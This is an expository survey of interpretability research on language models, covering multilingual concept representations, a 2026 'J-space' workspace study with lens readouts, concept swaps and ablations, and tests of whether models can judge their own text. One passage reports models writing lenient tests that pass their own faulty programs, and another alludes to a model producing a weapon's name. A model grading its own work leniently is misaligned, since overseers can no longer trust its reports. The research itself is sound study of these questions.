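Bar-Hillel gave an example against relying on nearby words. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, but the first is about a writing pen and the second about an enclosure. A program that only checks which words occur near "pen" will choose the writing pen both times. He attached the argument to his report *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), in which he also criticized what he called the overestimation of statistics.

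Richer statistics can handle this pair. A program could learn that "in the pen" usually refers to an enclosure, though it would then get "The ink was in the pen" wrong. It could also learn which things people describe as being in each kind of pen, such as ink in one and toys in the other. That would be enough for common combinations. For "The accordion was in the pen", the program would have to generalise from objects of similar size. A program that had learned to group objects by size would have some of the knowledge Bar-Hillel said it needed, even if it learned everything from text.

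So his argument rules out simple word statistics, but doesn't show which kind a language model uses. His sentence is a poor test because it is famous. A model's training data probably includes it with an explanation, just as it may include URYYB next to HELLO.

### English words between French and Chinese

If a model translates through meaning, its activations for the same idea in different languages should be similar at some point. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, looked for such a point in Llama 2, a family of models Meta trained on text that was about 90% English. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then *fleur* ("flower") without one. The researchers applied the logit lens at every layer. They chose 139 Chinese words that, like their English equivalents, are single tokens, so they could compare the probabilities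 of the two directly.

In the largest model, which has 80 layers, neither word had a noticeable probability in the first 40. The English word dominated from layer 41 to 70, although English appeared nowhere in the task. The Chinese word dominated from layer 71 on. The two smaller models followed the same pattern.

Wendler and colleagues are cautious about concluding that Llama 2 translates French into English and then English into Chinese, because the lens detects only the part of an activation that affects the scores of output words. On a scale where a typical output token would score 100%, the activations scored about 20% until layer 70 and about 30% afterwards, so the middle layers contain much that the lens can't detect. The researchers suggest that these layers represent concepts, and that English words are the closest to those concepts because the model saw so much English.

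English also appeared first in most languages when the model only had to repeat a word, though the effect was weaker. Repeating a word doesn't require its meaning, so a model may pass through this stage whether or not the task needs it. The lens results therefore can't show that translation depends on that stage.

### Changing the concept or the language

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested the dependence by patching. They ran Llama 2 7B on two prompts. One asked for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the other asked for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the activation at the last position of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time:

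| Layer copied | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

The middle row shows that the model can change the language of its answer while keeping the concept. It apparently determines the output language first and adds the concept a few layers later.

This could still mean that the model stores a separate French lemon and German lemon, and converts between them. To rule this out, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for one concept across several languages. Suppose that the activation for a concept in language i is the sum of a concept part c and a language part lᵢ. The average over n languages is then

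(1/n) Σ (c + lᵢ) = c + (1/n) Σ lᵢ

Averaging a word's representations across languages preserves the concept and blurs only the language. The researchers inserted the average for "book" into the prompt about a lemon, and the model wrote the Chinese word for "book". It translated better from these averages than from single languages. The average would have been useless if concept and language were inseparable. The result also held in six other models, and a model could define an averaged concept.

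The improvement may occur because averaging removes ambiguity. The average of the English "bank" and the French *banque*, for example, mostly keeps the financial sense. If so, the experiment gave the model a clearer concept than it would have produced by itself.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar separation in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, using a task that requires meaning more directly. They asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three attribution graphs, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while other features tracked the language. The researchers then replaced each of the three ingredients separately:

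- **The operation.** They replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, which they had taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used.
- **The word.** They replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", also from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
- **The language.** They replaced the features that detect the language of the prompt, and the answer changed language.

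These results pass the use test for the meaning of a word, because changing the meaning produced the appropriate new answer even in Chinese. But the intervention on the operation needed six times the normal strength. Of the 27 features the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. The step from "small" to "large" also works partly through attention, which the graphs leave out.

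The sharing extends beyond this prompt. The researchers compared paragraphs with their translations and found that features overlapped most in the middle layers. The overlap was greater in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

### Is the shared representation neutral?

Researchers disagree about how much the middle layers rely on English, and even about what the Llama 2 study showed. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) cites it as evidence that Llama 2 works internally in English, while *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) lists it among studies that support a language-neutral space.

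In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue that models pass through English when writing in other languages. They had four models write sentences in other languages and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens. In Mandarin, where no word is spelled as in English, the equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, a model trained on 23 languages. Nouns and verbs were more likely to pass through English than words such as "the" and "of".

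Schut and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards particular topics while they wrote in other languages. Steering vectors made from English text generally worked better than vectors made from text in the output language. This is stronger evidence than the lens because it concerns the models' behaviour. But a model trained on more English text may represent English more precisely, which would make the English vectors better even if the space were neutral between languages.

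However, a model doesn't need English to develop a shared space. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that a version of GPT-2 trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese still shared the most features across languages in its middle layers. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, the words the lens found in Llama 2 were mostly English when the question was in Chinese, but those in BLOOM, another multilingual model, came from a mixture of languages.

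Part of the disagreement comes from the tools. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026), Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut applied different methods to the same activations. One was the logit lens. Another recorded where activations for each language tend to lie, then checked which language's region a new activation fell into. In Llama 3.1, the lens indicated a lot of English in layers where the second method favoured the language of the prompt. When they followed two other models through training, the two kinds of method seldom agreed on the main language.

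Bayazit and colleagues can't say which method is right, because nobody has an independent record of a model's internal language. Each method has an obvious bias. The lens detects words, and common English words may be the easiest to detect. The second method was trained on text labelled by its input language, so it may pick up traces of the prompt that the model no longer uses.

A model that shares concepts across languages also isn't necessarily neutral between them. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained on English alone with models trained on English and a second language. In 32 comparisons, adding the second language changed where the models placed English concepts by more than the placement varied between separate English-only runs. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Haiku uses multilingual features but treats English as the default, because its features for largeness connect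 more strongly to English words than to words in other languages.

Whether translation passes through meaning depends less on this lean than on whether the middle stage is a concept or an English word. An English word would bring back Bar-Hillel's problem, because a model that translated French into Chinese through the word "bank" would confuse *banque* (a financial bank) with *rive* (the edge of a river). Translating through a concept would avoid this confusion.

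Word order suggests that the middle stage is at least not an English translation of the text. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) examined Llama 3 8B as it translated the German phrase for "the red apple" into French, where the noun comes first. The middle layers favoured the English word "apple" over "red". If the model had first composed an English phrase, it would have started with "red", so it was combining English words with French word order.

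In a patching experiment, the same study had Llama 3 translate "green car" into French and inserted activations from a run that translated "red chair" into Dutch. From layer 14 the model began with the adjective, as Dutch does, but still wrote the French word for "green". From layer 17 it wrote "green" in Dutch, and from layer 19 "red" in Dutch. Word order, language and concept therefore entered at different layers. This sequence held in eight of nine combinations of model and sentence type, but the separate effect of word order was modest, and negligible in the smallest model, mGPT. mGPT, which was trained on a balanced mixture of languages, also showed no English stage.

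### From words to sentences

Most of this evidence concerns single words or short phrases, but Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) studied whole sentences in *Translation Heads*. They gave models example translations spoiled in one of two ways. The examples had either correct translations in various wrong languages or unrelated sentences in the right language. The researchers then used patching to find which attention heads restored the missing information.

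The researchers found one small set of heads for the output language and a largely separate set for preserving meaning. They recorded these heads' average outputs and added them while a model processed a sentence with no instructions. With about 1% of the heads from each set, the model translated about as well as when asked to. Removing the heads disrupted translation, as removing concept heads did in Llama-2-7b.

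The heads for sameness of meaning probably don't carry the meaning itself. The researchers averaged their outputs over many different sentences, and the averages largely worked even when moved from one pair of languages to another. The heads seem to make the model match its output to the source, while the content comes from elsewhere. The experiment shows that models separate the two parts of the task, but not that they represent who did what to whom in a sentence before translating it.

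### Translating with a glossary

A model can also translate without knowing the source language. The main experiments in *Rashid* gave GPT-5.1 enciphered text from ten languages, which the model could not decipher. The prompt included up to two meanings for each dictionary match, three translated examples, and notes on grammar and word order.

The researchers scored the translations by how many short strings of characters they shared with a correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The mean scores for translation into English were:

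| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| The original language, without a cipher | 61 |
| Enciphered text with all the materials | 42 |
| The same, with instructions to decipher it first | 36 |
| Enciphered text alone | 26 |

The score of 26 is a baseline for text unrelated to the source. For example, without the materials, the model turned a sentence about a brother who had torn something out into a fluent sentence about a small, dark house. The materials raised the score a little less than halfway from this baseline to that of normal translation.

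Even that overstates how useful the translations were. The researchers had a language model list the errors in each one, and a single critical error was enough for the worst possible mark. Only 11.9% of the translations into English and 1% of those into the enciphered languages did better than that. A dictionary with nearly complete coverage helped, especially for translation into English, but the results remained well below normal.

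Some of the errors are the kind Bar-Hillel expected. In "firm famous for sausage", the dictionary supplied the wrong sense of "firm", and the model wrote *ferme*, which means "farm". A simple program that replaced each word with its dictionary entry translated "a bit" as *un bit*, a unit of computer memory. The language model also left out words whose meanings it had been given and translated idioms literally.

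These results show that a model can write something that looks like a translation without much of the source's meaning, but not that it translated without using any meaning. The glossary gave the model English words, and it could use what it knows about them to guess how they fit together. Searle's man in the room would also learn something about the story if his instructions included a Chinese-English dictionary. The model lacked the knowledge of the source language needed to work out which sense of a word applied and how the words related. Its low scores suggest that this knowledge contributes a great deal to ordinary translation.

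### The sense before the word

The most direct test of Bar-Hillel's argument would be to check whether a model represents the right sense of an ambiguous word before choosing a translation. There is evidence for parts of this. For example, when Feucht and colleagues filtered a model's activations at the word "cardinals", the filtered activations reflected the word's sense in the prompt.

*Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) studied invented words that each stood for more than one real word, with different meanings. When the researchers added a synonym to show which meaning was intended, the model's activations changed to reflect it, especially in the middle layers. Without the synonym, the activations tended towards the more frequent meaning. This tendency could cause mistranslations, because a model that misses the clue will choose the usual word. *Enhancing Large Language Models'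 Machine Translation via Dynamic Focus Anchoring* (2025) found that words with several meanings still cause models to mistranslate, and sometimes to fail on the whole sentence.

None of these studies changed the sense inside the model to see whether the translation changed with it. Bar-Hillel's sentences could be used for this, but the position of the clue matters because a model of this kind can only use earlier words. When it processes "pen" in "The pen was in the inkstand", it hasn't yet reached "inkstand", which settles the sense, whereas in "The inkstand was in the pen" the clue comes before "pen".

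A researcher could have a model translate that second sentence into French, and replace the activations at "pen" with those from "The ink was in the pen". If the model then wrote *stylo* instead of *parc* but still translated "inkstand" correctly, the researcher could conclude that the activations at "pen" carry the word's sense and that the translation depends on it. Swapping in activations from "The child was in the pen" should not change *parc*. To test for knowledge of size, the researcher could repeat the experiment with objects that people rarely mention with pens, such as an accordion.

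## Which tasks need the concepts a model can report and reason with?

Replacing the activations at "pen" would test whether a translation depends on the sense of one word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) examines more generally which tasks depend on the concepts that a model could put into words if asked. The earlier example, in which the label "adjective" entered the J-space only when the question required it, comes from this study. Its other experiments cover copying, decoding and translating, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

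### What an activation makes the model likely to say

The logit lens scores candidates for the next word, so it can miss a concept the model has looked up for later use. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internals of language models at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited. Given the text "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model looks up basketball as soon as it reaches "Jordan", although "basketball" is an unlikely next word there.

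The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes later words into account. For each layer l, the researchers calculate

Jₗ = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t) ]

Here h(l, t) is the activation at layer l and token position t, and h(final, t′) is the last layer's activation at position t′, where t′ is t or a later position. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in h(final, t′) changes when each number in h(l, t) is changed slightly on its own. E is the average over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each.

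Averaging over texts separates what a concept generally makes the model say from its effect in one text. In an invented example, a pattern represents the number seven. In a text where the model has to add one, slightly strengthening the pattern raises the score of "eight" by 0.6 and that of "seven" by 0.4. In two other texts, it raises "seven" by 0.3 and 0.5 and doesn't affect "eight". Over all three texts, it raises "seven" by an average of 0.4 and "eight" by only 0.2, whereas the first text alone would suggest that the pattern represents eight.

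To read an activation h from layer l, the researchers calculate

scores = W · norm(Jₗh)

where W is the model's own final matrix and norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before it. The tokens with the highest scores are the readout. Leaving out Jₗ gives the logit lens. The two agree closely in the last layers, but the J-lens finds recognisable concepts earlier. On tests with known intermediate concepts, it beat the logit lens even when the researchers averaged over only ten texts. Nanda notes that most of this advantage comes from counting later tokens, since versions limited to the current token did only slightly better than the logit lens.

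### Swapping one concept for another

The lens also gives each token in the vocabulary a direction in the activations, called its J-lens vector. To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how much of each vector an activation contains and exchange the amounts:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V is a matrix whose two columns are the vectors, c holds the amount of each, and σ swaps the two amounts. If an activation contains 3 units of "Spanish" and 0.5 of "French", the swap subtracts 2.5 units of the "Spanish" vector and adds 2.5 of the "French" one. The rest of the activation stays the same. To remove a concept, they subtract the activation's entire component along its vector.

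These edits change what the model reports. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" appeared in the readout just before the answer. After they swapped it for "rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby.

They also change answers that depend on an unspoken step. To give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, for example, the model has to infer "spider" before it can answer "8". Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to "6". Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap made the new answer the most likely one 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

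The vector for "spider" might contain a little of "eight", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. The researchers found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is evidence against this. Nanda, who says he has replicated the study's core claims on the openly available Qwen 3.6 27B, found the evidence less clear in that model, because the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the prompts he looked at.

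A stronger test compares the J-space with the rest of the activation. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a representation of the intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They split this representation into a part inside the J-space, which typically accounted for 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer on 61% of questions, while swapping the remainder changed it on 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when they also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers. So the model's reasoning depends mainly on the J-space part, even though most of its representation of the intermediate concept lies outside the J-space.

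### How much the J-space holds

The researchers measured the J-space by rebuilding activations from J-lens vectors, adding vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. This typically took about 25 vectors, which together never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions explained. The J-space was nearly empty in the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers it mostly contained the word the model was about to write.

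Twenty-five active vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, the readout at any comma contained only about six of the words it had read, and only one or two at any single layer. When the list was 80 related words, such as animals, nearly all of them appeared in the readout after the model had read only the first few. The J-space seems to have contained the category, which appeared in the readout as many animal names.

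In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare the figure of 25 with the usual estimate of three or four items for human working memory. They think the lens inflates the figure by counting several aspects of one thing separately. But Patrick Butlin and three co-authors point out in the invited collection that the lens could also undercount, because it misses concepts that don't correspond to a token.

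### Copying a sentence while thinking of fruit

The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the top word in the readout was "orange" over a range of layers, and it changed to the rest of "crookedly" only in the final layers. When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in the readout, followed by "seven" at later layers. None of these words appeared in the copied sentence.

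In a related test with 40 concepts, the model copied the sentence perfectly every time, and the concept reached the top five words of the readout in nearly every trial. Copying therefore seems to leave the J-space largely free, which makes sense if token induction heads can do the copying. So a perfect copy is not evidence that the J-space contained anything about the copied sentence.

Mental arithmetic is different. When the model had to keep a concept active and work out a sum while copying, the answer reached the top five in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when the sum was the only extra task. The concept and the answer also rarely appeared at the same token, whereas two concepts did so about as often as expected by chance.

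The instruction to concentrate may matter less than it seems, because mentioning a concept in the prompt was enough to put it in the J-space on most trials, and telling the model to focus on it added only a little. Telling the model the concept was irrelevant gave better evidence of control, since this reduced the concept's presence there to well below the level for a mention alone.

The J-space can also contain a concept that doesn't match the text. The researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. "Python" rose in the readout, but the output of a Python-code probe that used only the activation outside the J-space hardly changed. That part of the activation apparently still represented the code as JavaScript. A word in the J-space may therefore reflect the instructions, even when the model has read the text correctly.

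### Writing Spanish and knowing that it is Spanish

The clearest separation between tasks comes from short passages that never name their own language. The researchers asked different questions about each passage and swapped its language for another in the J-space while the model read the question. For a Spanish passage, with French as the replacement, the results were:

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
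|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

For the last question, the researchers had inserted a French sentence, and the model still noticed it after the swap. The results were similar across eight passages. The name of the language appeared in the readout about equally often in every task, including those where the model didn't need it, so reading the J-space alone would not have shown which answers depended on the name.

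The researchers call tasks like continuing the passage automatic. They call tasks like naming an author flexible, because the model has to take a fact and use it in whatever way the question asks. The terms come from psychology, where automatic tasks are well-practised ones that people can do without deliberate attention. But the researchers also suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space, which would make it true by definition that automatic tasks do without it. The distinction would be more useful if one could predict which tasks need the J-space, and the researchers say they can't yet do this for an arbitrary task.

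Another experiment used line length, which doesn't normally enter the J-space. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines at about the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". When they asked only for the first letter of that number, even more numbers appeared, and it answered "F". They then swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding one in the sixties, and the answers became "65" and "S", but the line breaks didn't move.

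The unchanged line breaks are weaker evidence than the unchanged Spanish, because a swap does little when the concept it replaces is barely active, and here the readout contained no numbers to replace. It is more informative that the model used the count correctly while the lens showed no sign of it. The count was either outside the J-space or in a form the lens can't read. The lens did show the count when a question required it, which favours the first explanation, but the model may store the count differently when it only has to break lines.

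### An English word behind a Chinese answer

The researchers also used the new lens to repeat an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues had asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small". They asked the question in Chinese, and the model answered with the Chinese word for "big". The English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the middle layers, along with the word "Chinese". When the researchers replaced the two English words with "long" and "longer", the model wrote the Chinese word for "long".

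Wendler and colleagues had found English words in the middle layers of Llama 2 but had not shown that its answers depended on them. In this example, the answer does depend on the direction that the lens labels "big". The label may still be misleading, because the direction could represent largeness in any language and be closest to an English word.

Individual features in the model fit this second account. When the researchers applied the lens to what activates one feature, they found words for water in several languages, along with common French words such as *avec* ("with"). The feature promotes the beginning of *eau*, the French for "water", and similar features do the same for the French words for "love" and "game". These features seem to combine a concept with an output language, which is what translating a single word requires, but none of them indicates how the words in a sentence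 relate.

### Fourteen tasks without the J-space

Each of these swaps replaced one or two concepts. To see which abilities need the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position. They kept the vectors for the tokens the model was most likely to write next, because removing those would have stopped it from giving its answer. The light, medium and heavy versions of the removal covered different ranges of layers.

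On ordinary documents, the ablation changed most predictions much less than it changed answers to two-step questions. The model remained fluent but lost some inferences from context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The researchers then tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks, with an intact Haiku 4.5 for comparison:

| Effect of the ablation on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Scores stayed at or near normal, even with heavy ablation | Multiple-choice exam questions, picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable |
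| Scores fell well below those of Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar (shift) cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, answering two-step questions, translating, writing sonnets |
| Scores held up much better with written working than without | School mathematics problems, which the researchers tested both ways |

The mathematics result fits the earlier finding that GPT-4 decoded ciphers better when it could write down each letter. A model that writes an intermediate result in its answer can read it back later and has less need to keep it in the J-space.

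The researchers conclude that without the J-space, the model can still parse and classify text but loses the ability to form an abstract picture of the context and write something that depends on it. The table also fits a simpler explanation. In all five tasks where performance held up, the model selects an answer from a few options or from words in the prompt, whereas in the seven where performance fell most, it has to produce the answer itself.

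Trivia questions are a useful case because they need little reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the tasks that don't involve the J-space. Yet the ablation hurt recall badly when the model had to supply the answer, and hardly affected it on exam questions that listed the options. One could test whether the answer format matters by turning the trivia questions into multiple-choice ones, or by asking the model which of four sentences a ciphertext encodes.

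Answer length may also explain some of the damage to translations, summaries and decoded messages. If the ablation spoiled one token in twenty, a one-word judgement would usually survive, but a 40-token translation would contain two mistakes on average, and each could cause more mistakes later in the text. Length can't explain all the results, because performance on two-step questions, which have short answers, still fell to near zero under heavy ablation.

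The tasks did not include copying a passage or assembling a word from initials. The closest to copying was finding an answer in a passage and repeating it, which the model could still do. Along with the citrus experiment, this suggests that exact copying needs little from the J-space.

### The steps or the message?

The cipher result doesn't show that a model holds the decoded message in its J-space, because the ablation removes whatever is most active at each position. While the model turns "Fgnl pnyz" into "Stay calm", the removed content might include the size of the shift, the current letter, the word "calm" before the model writes it, or the fact that the message is reassuring. Losing any of the first three could ruin the decoding, even if nothing in the model represented the message as reassuring.

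A model translating a sentence may also need "big" and "Chinese" in the J-space to write the Chinese word for "big", but this doesn't show that the meaning of the whole sentence is there too. Conversely, when a model decodes a message, the message might be in the J-space without helping the model decode it, just as "Spanish" was present while the model continued the passage.

Even a calculation may only partly use the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 appeared there in order. Swapping 42 for 63 made the model favour 70 (63 + 7), and swapping 21 for 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) much more likely. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. Counting through the alphabet might also happen outside it, with only the result for each letter entering the J-space.

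The researchers did not test whether a decoded message is itself in the J-space, but another of their experiments suggests how to. They wrote sentences that imply something without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants and the Louvre, which implies France. They then asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Whether the model needs a concept in the J-space can therefore depend on the instruction, even when the sentence is the same.

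A researcher could encode sentences like these with a shift cipher that the model decodes reliably, then remove different words from the J-space during decoding. One ablation would remove "France" and closely related words. Another would remove words for the procedure, such as "shift" and "alphabet", along with letters and numbers. If the model still decoded accurately without the first group but failed without the second, it would need the J-space for the steps but not for the message. Removing an unrelated country would show how much damage the intervention itself causes.

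The effect of removing "France" might depend on how predictable the message is. A model that guesses some of the words, as GPT-4 did, could use "France" to complete "Louvre" after misreading a letter. Removing "France" should then reduce accuracy more on likely messages than on unlikely ones. If a model follows the rule exactly, the removal should not affect its accuracy on either.

To test whether the message is in the J-space, a researcher could ask the model for the capital of the country the message implies, without letting it write any plaintext first, and swap "France" for "China" in the J-space. If the answer changed from Paris to Beijing, the model would have worked out what the message implied and used it. The researcher should also read the J-space during this run and during a second one in which the model only decodes the message. "France" might appear only when the question requires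 it, as "adjective" did. On the decoding run, the reading has to come before the model writes "croissants", because that word would itself suggest France.

### What the lens can miss

A negative result in such an experiment would be hard to interpret. The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can only show "photosynthesis" as the fragment "phot". The researchers also built a version for about 12,700 common words, including words of several tokens. This version finds longer words more reliably, but it sometimes shows the final answer too early instead of the intermediate steps.

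The larger problem for studying messages is that the lens lists words without their relations, so its readout could be the same for "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog." A question whose answer depends on those relations would be a better test.

Swaps can also fail for reasons unrelated to the task. In 192 trials, the researchers exchanged one country, month, animal or number for another and asked for a related fact. The expected answer became the most likely one in only 76 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 swaps between countries worked, but none of the 48 between number words did, even though swapping line lengths and the intermediate results of a calculation had worked. These results are a reason to use France and China in the proposed experiment and to be cautious about any conclusion that rests on swapping the size of a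 shift.

The researchers also don't know whether the first third of the layers seems empty because it contains nothing the model could report or because the lens fails to read it. Yang and colleagues found that models use words rebuilt from separate letters mostly in the early layers, so the lens could miss some of that processing.

### Outside views

Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory that inspired the study. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain work separately, and information becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a workspace they all share. Dehaene and Naccache think the J-space meets this criterion. They are particularly struck that a line's length, which the model can use automatically, can become reportable when a question requires it.

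Their comments also led to an experiment on simple recall. The experiment uses sequences in which the first word determines the last, with a varying number of words in between. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". According to Dehaene and colleagues, preliminary results indicate that removing the J-space makes the sequence harder for the model to complete when the gap is long, but not when the two words are adjacent. If this holds up, whether a task needs the J-space can depend on how far apart the relevant words are, even when the rule stays the same.

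Nanda is convinced that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory, and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. He is less sure about the study's finer claims about this memory's structure, and suspects that some may not hold in other models. He also expects the lens to miss important concepts and to show some that aren't there.

Butlin and his co-authors accept that the model can report and reason with some of its representations, but they are not convinced that these form a single system. The researchers selected the vectors for promoting later words, so the vectors' wide effects are not surprising. One mechanism might make some concepts available because they help with arithmetic, and a separate one might make others available because they help with writing. Removing the J-space would then disable several mechanisms at once, so cipher decoding and translation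 could fail for unrelated reasons.

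## Can a model judge a text it has written itself?

A model can read what it has written like any other text. After decoding "Fgnl pnyz", for example, it can read "Stay calm" in plain English. Judging can also be easier than writing, just as recognizing a rhyme is easier than thinking of one.

But the same model writes the text and judges it, so whatever caused a mistake may also keep the model from noticing it. A model that has learned the wrong birthplace for someone will write it and then approve it. Training may also favour consistency, because most texts don't contradict themselves from one sentence to the next. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that once a model has stated something false, what it writes next often agrees with it. A model may also be slow to react to its own words, as Haiku was after it had written the weapon's name.

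### Writing an answer and recognising one

Early results were mixed. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that models can estimate whether their answers are true. According to the summary in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), larger models gave answers reasonably well-calibrated probabilities when the options came in the right format. If a model is calibrated, about 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely are right. This is useful, but it doesn't let the model identify which of those answers are wrong.

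The researchers behind *The Generative AI Paradox* were more pessimistic. They stated their hypothesis as a comparison with people:

if g(human, t) = g(model, t), then u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

Here g measures how well a person or model produces answers to task t, u measures how well they do on tests of understanding, and ε is a reasonably large margin. The hypothesis is that a person who writes as well as a model would understand more than the model does. This can be true even if the model understands at least as well as it writes.

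One of the two tests of understanding turned a writing task into a multiple-choice question. On 10 of 13 sets of language tasks, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote better answers than people but was worse at choosing the right one, and on 7 of the 13 this was true of both models. GPT-4 picked the correct summary of a document every time when the wrong options were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, while people's accuracy stayed high.

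The other way was to question the models about passages they had written. For example, a model wrote an article to fit a given summary and then had to pick the best summary of its article. The researchers used only passages that people had checked, but the models still made frequent errors and answered less accurately than people did. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a story in which friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then said that the story mentioned only one design.

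This is a report test on finished text, and GPT-4 sometimes failed it. But the comparison was with human readers, so the results don't show that GPT-4 had particular trouble with its own writing. It might have made the same mistakes about a story by someone else.

### When a model rejects its own example

A later study, *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), addressed the question more directly by testing whether models' answers are consistent with each other. A model has potemkin understanding, named after the fake façades of Potemkin villages, if it correctly answers questions that would prove a person understood a concept but then applies the concept wrongly.

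The seven models in the main test correctly defined concepts from literature, game theory and psychology 94% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when they had to produce an example that met certain conditions. They misjudged about 27% of the examples they had to classify. They made errors less often when judging examples than when writing them, but guessing would get half the judgements right and hardly any of the examples.

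To test for consistency, the researchers asked a model for something that was, or was not, an example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme (a near-rhyme). In a separate query, they asked the same model whether it was one. In another test, a model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded the answers. The researchers also had it write slightly wrong answers, to catch models that approve everything. They doubled the error rates so that 1 would mean chance. The table gives the original percentages, for which chance is 50%:

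| Model | Disagreed with its own example | Misgraded its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.5 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 25 |
| o3-mini | 1.5 | 33 |

The two columns rank the models very differently, so "consistency with oneself" is probably not a single ability. Also, when a model doesn't accept its own text, the mistake may be in the text or in the later judgment. Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then did not accept that answer. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and afterwards recognised that they didn't rhyme.

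A model's agreement with its own text is weaker evidence than its disagreement, because a model with a consistent misunderstanding will approve its own mistakes. *Coding Triangle* (2025) shows this with programs. When models wrote both a program and its tests, the programs did up to 40% better than on the true tests. When the models chose only the inputs and a correct program supplied the expected outputs, the advantage was at most 5%. Much of the leniency therefore seems to come from expected outputs that repeat the program's errors. The models' own tests still caught some faults.

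### The same mistake in two places

In all these tests, a model might fail because it doesn't know the right answer. Tsui designed *Self-Correction Bench* to distinguish this from failing to correct an error despite knowing the answer. For example, the question might be 1 + 1 and the error "The answer is 3." The test puts the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. If the model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, a lack of arithmetic knowledge can't explain the failure.

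The measure compares how often the model reaches the right answer in each version:

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in its own reply) / P(correct | error in the user's message)

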